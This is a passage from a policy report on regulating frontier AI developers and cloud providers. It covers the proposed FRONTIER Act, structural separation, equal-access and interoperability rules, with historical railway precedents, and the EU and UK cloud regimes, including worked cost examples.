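A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models from small developers, though they think the frontier would still need rules of its own.

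The proposal moves towards structural regulation because the law would apply to the company itself, and officials would have to trace who controls whom to enforce it. But the billion-dollar threshold identifies companies that are likely to create new risks, and it is a bad measure of market power. A dominant cloud provider could escape the law by leaving model development to others, while a developer with a tiny share of sales could be covered. A covered company could still own a cloud business, buy competitors and turn customers away. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a precedent for rules that depend on a firm's size, but their proposal has no equivalent of banking law's limits on other lines of business.

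### Federal bills and company blueprints

Congress has begun to borrow the idea. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft is still a discussion document, but in July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

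Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- **Frontier developers**, which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit.
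- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They must give a licensed outside body continuous access to check whether their precautions are adequate.

The bill's penalties are much heavier than those in the state laws. A violation could cost $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. In exchange, the bill would override the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to the summary, the override covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so a state could probably still pass an equal-access law.

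The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Until that changes, the three state laws may serve as a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to withdraw from those states, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests.

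OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June 2026, proposing what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the shared core of the state laws and then displace them. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the office could not block a release, and that a developer could release a model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan worries more that Congress could displace the state laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

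Other companies disagree about how much power the government should have. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five of them. Anthropic wants an agency that can block dangerous models, and Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator license both models and the data centres that train them. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta opposes review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. None of the positions compared would restrict what a developer may own or require it to serve competitors. This is unsurprising from large developers, but it means their public disagreement covers only some of the available policies.

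### The approaches compared

| Approach | What triggers a duty | What the firm must change | Who decides | What happens to market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation promotion | Usually nothing, apart from conditions on aid | Very little | Companies, with help from permit and funding agencies | Falls if rivals get the new capacity; may rise if the largest firms keep it |
| Risk regulation | A model's training compute, often with the developer's revenue | Testing, disclosure, incident reports and security | Developers write the safety plans; officials or auditors check them | Stays mostly as it was, with some added cost of entry |
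| Entity-based regulation | A company's total spending on AI | Risk management across the company, perhaps including its governance | Legislators set the duties; a regulator supervises | Stays mostly as it was, though officials learn who controls whom |
| Public-utility regulation | An essential service with weak competition | Customers, terms, prices or lines of business | A public commission | Faces direct limits, unless the rules also keep out rivals |
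| Strategic-industry regulation | The state's dependence on the firm | Security, production priorities, ownership and exports | The executive branch | May rise if the state favours a few trusted suppliers |

### Do risk rules entrench large firms?

Critics of risk regulation argue that large developers can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff, while their challengers cannot. Supporters reply that the laws exempt small companies. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say its spending tiers do this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold reduces the pressure towards concentration and lets regulators focus their limited staff on the firms that matter most.

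The reply works for most startups, which build applications or small models and will never train anything near 10²⁶ operations. It works less well for the few that might challenge the leaders. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Suppose an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's large tier would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add 3 per cent to its spending. It would add 0.3 per cent for a company at the threshold of the top tier. This puts the smaller developer at a real disadvantage, though a small one compared with the cost of chips.

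Delay could do more damage. Because a model usually keeps its lead for only a few months, a two-month wait for a licence could use up much of the time in which a challenger's model is worth switching to. The same wait would hurt an established developer less, because it has other products to sell. The objection that regulation entrenches incumbents is therefore more serious against licensing, which Microsoft proposed, than against the disclosure and audit duties that states have passed.

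A fixed compute threshold can also become stricter without a change in the law, because more companies will cross 10²⁶ operations as computing power gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, which helps if they do so promptly. Revenue thresholds can be too lenient, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product would escape the higher tiers however dangerous its research.

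Size thresholds don't limit a firm's influence over the rules. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing office would develop its methods with the companies it tests, and Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards can be influenced by whichever firm knows most. A method designed around the leading firms' models might suit a challenger's model poorly, especially if the challenger publishes its weights and so cannot monitor users or recall the model. Much of the pressure on the leaders' prices comes from open-weight models, so a rule that discouraged their release could strengthen the leaders far more than audit costs would.

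There is little direct evidence yet of how these laws affect concentration. The state laws are new, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. The OECD's count of language-model developers rose, but most of the period it covers came before California's law took effect. Under the laws' texts, a startup below every threshold avoids most of the paperwork, but none of them gives it a right to the same terms as its cloud provider's own model team.

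## What would separation, equal access and interoperability require of AI companies?

An AI startup that rents computing power from a company with its own AI model is buying from a competitor. Lawmakers could forbid that company to own both the computing and model businesses (separation), require it to treat the startup as it treats its own model team (equal access), or make it easier for the startup to switch providers (interoperability). All three have precedents in American transport or telephone law. In September 2025, Ramzanali combined them in a blueprint for regulating cloud computing, with a sample federal bill attached.

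### Separating the cloud from AI models

Around 1900, many railways that carried American coal also had interests in the mines. Adams's *Coalminers and Coordination Rights* describes how these railways used their tracks to control the coal trade. They gave coal cars to selected mines, and some made every mine along the line sell through the railway's own agency. The Norfolk and Western came to own 300,000 acres of coal land in West Virginia, and more than a third of the coal it hauled came from mines that paid it royalties. Independent mine owners complained to state legislatures and then to Congress.

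Congress responded with the Hepburn Act (U.S. Congress, 1906). From May 1908, its "commodities clause" barred a railway from carrying across state lines any goods that it had mined or made, or in which it had "any interest direct or indirect". The clause exempted timber and supplies for the railway's own use.

The government soon sued the railways that carried about four-fifths of the country's anthracite, most of it from mines that they or their subsidiaries ran. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railway an interest in the coal, provided that the company had been set up in good faith. A railway could therefore keep its mines by moving them into a subsidiary. One railway created a coal company and sold its coal to that company at the mouth of the mine, just before transporting it. The Court ruled against that arrangement in 1915 because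 the buyer was not free to run its business independently. The clause lasted until 1995, when the law that abolished the railway commission also eliminated it.

Ramzanali's bill would separate the cloud from the layers above it. It covers companies of any size that sell infrastructure as a service (basic computing, storage and networking) or platform as a service (tools for building and running software on that infrastructure). Twelve months after the bill became law, neither the cloud provider nor its parent could own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications. They would also have to give up software as a service (finished programs that customers use online). The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

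The ban is very broad. Amazon's online shop uses AI, so Amazon would have to part with either the shop or its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Read literally, the ban would even cover Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use other developers' models.

Several things could stay together:

- **Infrastructure and platform tools.** Ramzanali thinks that separating these from each other is not feasible today.
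- **Chips.** The separation clause does not mention them, so a cloud company could go on designing its own.
- **Internal AI.** A cloud company could use AI to run its data centres, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers.
- **Private clouds.** Meta could keep training models in its own data centres if it did not rent them out.

The exemption for private clouds would let a developer that can afford to build its own cloud remain integrated. Developers that sell computing services would find it harder to do so. Synergy Research Group now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest cloud providers. If what Anthropic sells counts as a platform service, the bill would forbid it from owning its models, a result Ramzanali presumably did not intend.

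The bill treats investments more carefully than the Hepburn Act did. A cloud provider would "control" a developer if it held 25 per cent of the shares, had a right to 25 per cent of the profits or could appoint a quarter of the board. In 2025 Microsoft had a claim to 49 per cent of OpenAI's future profits up to a limit, which would have exceeded the threshold, while Alphabet's 14 per cent stake in Anthropic would have been below it.

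A smaller stake could still be illegal if it gave the provider a "beneficial interest", which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has found information sharing in the big cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Alphabet's stake might well have failed this test. A railway could get around the commodities clause by holding shares in a coal company, and the bill's wording would make a similar workaround much harder. A small, purely passive stake would remain legal, even though the provider would still profit when the developer did well.

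Officials could find most breaches in share registers, investment contracts and staff lists. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and an injured company could sue for three times its losses.

### The case for integration

Some developers reject the comparison with railways. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that a railway is fixed while a cloud keeps changing, and that no natural boundary divides a cloud's basic services from the products built on them. Its main example of the benefits of integration is Nitro, custom hardware and software that Amazon built to make its cloud faster and more secure. It argues that Amazon probably would not have built Nitro without a full range of services to use it in. American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* adds that after a break-up, customers would have to buy servers, platforms and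 software from different companies and link them together, which would cost more and be less secure.

Nitro is a weak argument against Ramzanali's bill, because a separated cloud company could keep both the hardware and the platform services that run on it. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly suggest keeping chips and clouds together, and separating both from the layers above, if regulators decide that the two work better under one owner.

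Integration may matter more between chips and models. Google designs its own chips, installs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. If Google had to split, two companies would have to negotiate what its engineers can now settle among themselves. Separate companies can coordinate to some extent. Microsoft designed its Maia chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. But Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by 2025 and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic, so neither case shows that companies without such ties would work together as closely. The bill would also end such investments, and developers would have to raise the money elsewhere.

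There is also an economic argument about prices. When a supplier and its customer both have market power, each adds a profit margin, whereas a merged company adds only one. Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) traces this argument to the Chicago School, a group of scholars whose ideas reshaped American antitrust policy in the 1980s.

Separating a cloud company from its AI developer can raise prices and reduce their combined profit if each is a monopolist. Suppose a unit of computing costs $20 to supply, and a developer can turn it into a unit of AI service at no further cost. Customers would take 100 units if the service were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model makes the most money by charging $60 a unit and selling 40 units. If two separate monopolists own them, the cloud company charges the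 developer $60 a unit, the developer charges customers $80, and sales fall to 20 units.

The extra $20 depends on the developer having a monopoly. If many developers compete until none can add a margin, customers pay $60 whether or not the cloud company owns a model. The OECD counted eight developers offering the best performance available at a given price, so double margins are currently a poor reason to keep models and clouds under one owner.

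### Equal access and posted prices

A separated cloud company could no longer favour its own model, but it could still favour one customer over another. The Hepburn Act addressed this problem too. It required every railway to file its rates with the commission, post them at its stations and give thirty days' notice of any change. A railway could not charge anyone more or less than the posted rate, or secretly return part of the money as a rebate. A shipper who knowingly took a rebate committed a crime and could forfeit three times its value. The Act allowed one large exception to equal treatment. In wartime, troops and war materials went first if the president demanded it.

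Ramzanali's bill would similarly require cloud providers to publish all their prices and their policies on refusing customers and allocating scarce capacity. Providers could not discriminate between similar customers in access, price or quality of service. A provider's own businesses and any company it has invested in would count as customers. A provider therefore could not give a developer better treatment because it held a passive stake in that developer, even if the stake was small enough to comply with the separation rule.

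The bill also bans volume discounts, discounts for committed spending and free cloud credits. This goes beyond equal treatment, since a published discount treats customers equally if anyone who buys the same amount can get it. Credits can also help startups that have no revenue yet. Ramzanali objects that private discounts make real prices hard to compare, and that credits reach startups just as they are making technical choices that will be hard to reverse. Publishing the discounts would make prices easier to compare, but it would not stop free credits from drawing in startups before they know what leaving will cost.

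Ramzanali cites an FTC finding that one large cloud provider gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a big AI partner. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips, its partner orders 900 and a startup orders 300. If the provider fills the partner's order first, the startup gets 100. If it cuts both orders in the same proportion, the partner gets 750 and the startup gets 250. An inspector could tell from the orders and allocation records which method the provider had used. The proportional method would give customers a reason to inflate their orders, so the provider might have to ask for deposits.

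Model developers can also refuse customers, as Anthropic did in June 2025 when it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

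A strict equal-access rule would not have allowed Anthropic to refuse Windsurf because of its prospective owner, since such a rule is meant to make companies serve competitors. The shortage might have been a valid reason if Anthropic had rationed similar customers in the same way. The rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose for model access forbids only unreasonable discrimination, which leaves more room for dispute. Anthropic could argue that a rival might use Claude's answers to improve its own models, but prohibiting such use in every customer's contract would be a narrower way to deal with that risk than refusing to sell. Any equal-access law would also need an exception for dangerous customers.

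Existing antitrust law would probably not have helped Windsurf. Under the "essential facilities" doctrine, courts once required some owners of unique facilities, such as the companies that controlled the railway bridges across the Mississippi at St Louis, to admit their competitors. Lina Khan writes that before 2004 the doctrine might have applied to a dominant technology platform that shut out independent firms, but that the law since then makes such cases much harder to bring. Anthropic was also one of several leading developers, so its model was hardly unique.

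American freight railways still have an enforceable duty to serve. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, BNSF, the largest freight railway in the United States, broke this duty by cutting service to a coal customer below a reasonable level. ICLE says the duty is real, but its limits often depend on a regulator's judgement. AI companies and their customers could expect similar disputes over how long a delay is reasonable or which customers count as alike.

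### Why separation may be easier to enforce

Equal prices do not always put an integrated company and its rivals on an equal footing. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a cloud company $2 to provide, and it charges everyone $5, including its own model team. If the team sells the work done in that hour for $4, it loses $1 on paper, but the cloud division makes $3, so the company as a whole gains $2. A startup that pays $5 and sells at $4 loses $1. The company can therefore charge everyone the same price and still drive the startup out of business. To prevent this, a regulator would have to control the price or separate the two businesses.

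Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to neutrality because it is easier to enforce. To enforce neutrality, a regulator has to audit how a company treats each customer or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Under separation, owning a prohibited business is itself illegal, so the regulator doesn't need to examine the company's conduct or motives. They also recommend equal access, because an independent cloud company could still refuse some customers or charge customers different prices.

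Their argument is convincing once everyone agrees where the boundary lies, but agreement can take years. The Supreme Court was still deciding in 1915 what a law passed in 1906 prohibited, and that dispute was over coal, which is much easier to identify than an AI application. A cloud company might add a small model to a database service and call the model a feature. Ramzanali proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publish a description of common cloud services within six months. The description would need updating as products changed.

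### Interoperability and what customers can take with them

Telephone numbers are the usual model for interoperability rules. Changing phone companies was a nuisance when it meant giving everyone a new number, so in 1996 Congress required companies to let customers keep their old ones. In the same law, Congress required telephone networks to connect, so that a new company's customers could call people on the largest network. This made it easier for small companies to compete.

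Ramzanali's bill has an equivalent of each rule. Its data portability rule would help customers leave a provider. The provider would have to give them whatever they had stored or produced, and data about their activity, without charge or undue delay and in an open format if one existed.

Interoperability would help customers who use several clouds at once, perhaps to train a model where chips are cheapest and run it elsewhere. Every year NIST would list the widely used services that could feasibly be made interoperable on technical grounds. Providers would have to make those services work with their competitors' at no charge to customers. The European Union's Data Act already sets rules for switching between clouds.

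For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that a business could move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting the connection. They also raise the possibility of requiring federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This is meant to stop one company from gaining an unbeatable lead through its users' data, but it seems less urgent now that developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning.

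A common API would not make models interchangeable the way telephone lines are. A customer can copy a prompt to a new model, but instructions refined over months for one model may produce worse or differently formatted answers from another, so the customer has to test them again. Fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular task, changes the numerical settings inside one model, and those changes are useless in a model with a different design. The owner of a closed model also seldom lets customers take the tuned version away. The customer can, however, take the examples used for the tuning and pay to repeat the process elsewhere. Many applications also search documents by converting them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. A new embedding model produces different numbers, so the customer has to convert every document again.

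Breaches of a portability rule would be fairly easy to find. An inspector could open an account, try to leave, and record any fees, delays or missing data. Engineers can also test whether two services really work together, though this is harder to judge.

Standards can slow innovation if every new feature has to wait until competitors support it. High Scalability accepts that the lack of a standard cloud interface makes it hard to switch providers, but says the technology may need several more stages of development before a standard is practical. It sees switching costs as an engineering problem that effort and investment can fix. Ramzanali's list would cover only widely used services, so a provider could still sell a new one with its own interface.

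Some obstacles are business decisions that engineers cannot fix. Cloud providers have charged customers to move data out but not in. The American Action Forum, which opposes separation, reports that Microsoft has charged up to five times as much for its software when a customer runs it on another company's cloud. The group favors using existing antitrust law against that practice.

### An application builder that wants to leave

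The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* gives the example of a company building an AI application. The company starts on AWS because an investor arranged free credits, and it writes its software with Amazon's tools. It then finds that Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude but not OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini, as was the case in September 2025, and considers moving to Microsoft's Azure.

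Suppose the builder has 200 terabytes of data and AWS charges five cents a gigabyte to move it, for a total of $10,000. Rewriting the software for Azure costs $120,000 in engineers' time, and adapting the prompts and repeating the fine-tuning costs another $60,000. The builder also owes AWS $110,000 under a contract that gave it a discount in return for a spending commitment. The table shows what the builder would pay under each part of Ramzanali's bill, assuming that common interfaces remove two-thirds of the rewriting.

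| Cost of leaving | Today | Separation | Equal access | Interoperability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Rewriting software | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Adapting to a new model | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Remaining commitment | $110,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $110,000 | $0 |
| Total | $300,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 | $210,000 | $100,000 |

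The data fee is the smallest cost in this example, although it attracts a lot of criticism. Equal access saves the builder more, because the bill bans commitments of this kind, but the builder would have started without free credits or a discount. With all three rules in force, most of the remaining cost comes from the differences between models, which no cloud regulation can remove.

Separation could remove customers' reason to switch cloud companies, though it would not make switching cheaper. A cloud company with no stake in any developer would want to offer every popular model, but Congress would have to rewrite the ban to let it resell them. OpenAI would also have to agree to the resale of its models, which an exclusive contract with Microsoft could prevent.

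The builder may not need to move. Ramzanali notes that customers can use almost any model outside a cloud provider's built-in menu, though less conveniently. The builder could stay on AWS and buy access directly from OpenAI, avoiding the data fee and the rewriting. It would then depend on OpenAI to keep selling to it, so an equal-access duty on model developers might help this builder more than any of the rules on clouds.

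## What utility-style rules do cloud companies already face in Europe and Britain?

Cloud companies in Europe already must follow rules similar to some in Ramzanali's proposed cloud bill. The European Union gives cloud customers a legal right to leave their provider, and in December 2026 it put Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under rules written for dominant digital platforms. EU financial supervisors can also inspect the technology companies that banks depend on. Britain's competition authority found many of the same problems in the cloud market but has so far relied on voluntary promises from Amazon and Microsoft.

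### The right to leave a provider

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch to another provider or to their own machines. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The whole process should therefore take about three months, or up to nine in difficult cases, unless the customer asks for longer.

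Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs it, and after that date it may charge nothing. If a customer uses two clouds side by side, the provider may still recover the cost of moving data between them.

The Act's technical duties depend on the service. A company that rents out basic computing and storage must take all reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results on the new cloud. Providers of platform tools and finished software mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. The law is therefore weaker for proprietary tools, which are much of the reason leaving is difficult.

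The application builder in the earlier example faced $300,000 in costs to leave AWS. From January 2027, the Data Act would save the builder the $10,000 data fee, and open interfaces might reduce the $120,000 cost of rewriting its software. The builder could still owe the $110,000 left on its spending commitment, because the Act does not treat early-termination penalties as switching charges.

ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026), the most detailed case against the EU's newer rules, reports that Google, AWS and Microsoft removed or sharply cut their fees for leaving in 2024, before the Data Act applied. ICLE doubts that European law was the cause, since the cuts were worldwide. But Google announced its change on 11 January 2024, the day the Data Act entered into force, and a company may find one worldwide policy simpler than a separate European one. The law probably had some influence, though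 competition may have contributed. Lower fees are not evidence that more customers are switching.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms businesses need to reach their customers. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), cloud companies had escaped gatekeeper designation because they sell mostly to other businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

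The European Commission can also designate a service that misses those thresholds if an investigation finds that the service is an important gateway with an entrenched position. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. They have six months to comply. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the main reasons are that AWS and Azure are the EU's largest clouds, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave.

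The case also involved AI. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) had described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud, and found that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

Designation brings several duties that bear on the cloud:

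- **Switching software.** A gatekeeper cannot restrict users from switching between software and services that they reach through its platform. Kirkwood suggests that the Commission could use this rule to unbundle programs that a cloud provider sells together.
- **Moving data.** It must let users transfer their data continuously and in real time.
- **Customers' data.** It cannot use information from services hosted on its cloud to compete with the businesses that run them, as a Commission official explained in Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*.
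- **Ending a contract.** It cannot impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on a customer who wants to leave.

The Data Act leaves the application builder's $110,000 commitment in place, but the duty on ending contracts could help with it. Amazon would have a reasonable defence, since the builder accepted the commitment in return for a discount. The Commission would have to decide when recovering a discount becomes a penalty.

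The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA. After at least three findings of non-compliance in eight years, it can open a further investigation and may then order the company to sell part of its business. Structural separation is therefore a last resort under the DMA, whereas Ramzanali's bill would require it from the start.

It is unclear how well the DMA's duties suit the cloud. Kirkwood notes that the drafters wrote few of them with cloud computing in mind. In a third investigation, which was still open when it designated the two companies, the Commission is examining whether the rules can deal with unfair practices in the sector. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has said that cloud providers may face interoperability requirements later.

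### The objections to designation

Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Amazon also argues that designation could discourage investment in infrastructure and slow Europeans' access to AI, according to Faisal.

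Market shares give Microsoft's complaint some support. In the first quarter of 2026, Azure had 21 per cent of the world market and Google had 14, a gap of seven points. By the third quarter, the gap was three points, according to Synergy. These shares are worldwide, while the Commission's case concerns Europe, but if Google keeps gaining, the Commission will find it harder to justify treating Microsoft, the second-largest provider, as a gatekeeper and leaving Google, the third-largest, alone.

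ICLE objects that a cloud is an input to a business's product, much like electricity, and not a gateway to its customers. Amazon's marketplace stands between shoppers and sellers because shoppers go there to find sellers, but someone who uses a banking app has no dealings with the cloud it runs on. In ICLE's view, a law that covered every important input would just regulate companies for being large. ICLE accepts that the DMA lists cloud computing among the services that the Commission may designate, but argues that the Commission still has to prove that each cloud controls access to customers.

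This is a serious legal objection that the EU's courts may have to settle, but it is a much weaker argument about policy. Utility law has long treated a business's dependence on an input, such as electricity, as a reason to regulate the supplier. ICLE's comparison may show that the EU has chosen an awkward law for the cloud, but not that the cloud should go unregulated.

ICLE also disputes that AWS and Azure are entrenched. It cites falling prices, new AI-focused providers with about 5 per cent of the market, and a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents ran at least some work on AWS and 79 per cent on Azure. The main price study is old, covering 2009 to 2016, and ICLE concedes that list prices for some services have changed little since then. The survey shows that many customers use both clouds, but a company may keep its payroll on one and its website on the other without being able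 to move either cheaply. The growth of new providers is better evidence, particularly for AI work, because customers are often choosing a provider for that work for the first time.

### Britain's voluntary route

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the cloud market in October 2023, after the communications regulator Ofcom raised concerns about data fees and interoperability. The CMA's inquiry group published its findings in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the British market, according to *Dominance of Amazon and Microsoft in cloud harming competition, UK says*. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched providers each year, and both companies had earned returns above their cost of capital for a sustained period.

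High returns can come from efficiency or a risky early investment that succeeded, but they are harder to explain that way when they last for years and almost no customers leave. Low switching alone is weaker evidence of market power, because satisfied customers also stay. Amazon and Microsoft replied that the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition", as quoted in BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe*.

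In the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the inquiry group recommended that the authority prioritise investigating whether to give both companies "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services, but imposed no remedies itself. SMS is the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, but the CMA writes conduct rules for each company instead of applying one fixed list. A rule could, for example, limit how Microsoft licenses software for use on other clouds.

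In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations for now. It accepted commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on data fees and interoperability, which Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments* describes as non-binding. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* lists the speed of technical change and the government's instruction to favour economic growth among the influences on the board. Doug Gurr, the board's chair and a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

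Opinion on the promises was divided. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's approach sensible and pragmatic, and said voluntary changes help avoid a remedy's unintended consequences (The Stack, *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*). Mark Boost, who runs the small British cloud provider Civo, said arrangements outside the SMS system would have no real impact (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*).

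The CMA's review in October 2026 partly supports both of them. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had cut switching fees but needed to do more, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the authority began collecting evidence on two technical obstacles, according to *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026). One is identity and access management, which controls which people and programs may use a company's systems. The other is Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines. A company that moves clouds may have to rebuild its setup for both.

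The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's business software, opening an SMS investigation in May 2026 and proposing designation in October. Designation could lead to rules on Microsoft's software licences, but it would not put AWS or Azure itself under SMS rules.

### Supervising the banks' suppliers

Financial supervisors worry more about cloud outages than cloud prices. Kirkwood reports that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. If many banks rely on the same provider, a similar failure could stop payments at all of them at once.

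The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate some suppliers as critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how much financial firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it.

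In November 2025, the authorities put 19 companies on their first list, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle, and the data-centre companies Equinix and InterXion. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

One of the three authorities leads supervision of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including data centres outside the EU under certain conditions. A supplier that obstructs this work faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €365 billion, the maximum would be €10 million a day.

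The authority has less power to change what a supplier does. It can only recommend improvements, for instance to security or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them, and the authority can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. This would be hard to do with a major cloud provider, because the banks would suffer as well.

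Britain's regime for "critical third parties" gives regulators more direct powers. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set binding rules for them and issue them with directions. Designated suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents and assess their own compliance every year. The rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind only designated suppliers, and a year later the Treasury had not designated any.

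### Which rules reach AI

| Regime | Cloud companies covered | Main control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Providers of every size | Right to switch | In force; switching charges end in January 2027 |
| EU DMA | AWS and Azure | Limits on lock-in and use of customers' data | Companies have until June 2027 to comply |
| EU DORA | Suppliers critical to finance | Inspection and recommendations | In force |
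| UK cloud commitments | AWS and Microsoft | Lower fees, better interoperability | Voluntary; CMA wants more |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury names | Binding resilience rules | Rules in force since January 2025 |

These rules cover AI computing power when a provider rents it out as a cloud service. A startup that trains a model on AWS in Europe has the same right to leave the provider as a retailer that keeps its records there. The Data Act also covers Google and the specialised AI clouds, which the DMA decisions leave out. A developer that trains models in its own data centres and rents nothing out falls outside the rules on cloud customers, and would also fall outside Ramzanali's bill.

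None of the five rules gives a startup a right to scarce chips. The DMA requires fair and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. If a European startup's provider served a favoured partner first, the startup could move to another provider that had chips to spare, but these rules would not entitle it to a proportional share.

These rules mostly do not cover frontier models. The DMA has no category for AI models, so it covers a model only as part of a service it does list. The designation of AWS may therefore affect how Amazon sells models through Bedrock, but not how Anthropic sells Claude directly. It is also unclear whether a model's API counts as a cloud service under the Data Act. If it does, customers could take their inputs and the model's outputs with them. They probably could not take a fine-tuned version of a closed model,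 because the Act lets providers withhold trade secrets.

These laws would therefore do little to help a European company like Windsurf if a model developer cut it off. The company could perhaps export its data, but it would have to rely on general competition law or its contract to regain access.

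## Could regulators set prices and approve construction for AI?

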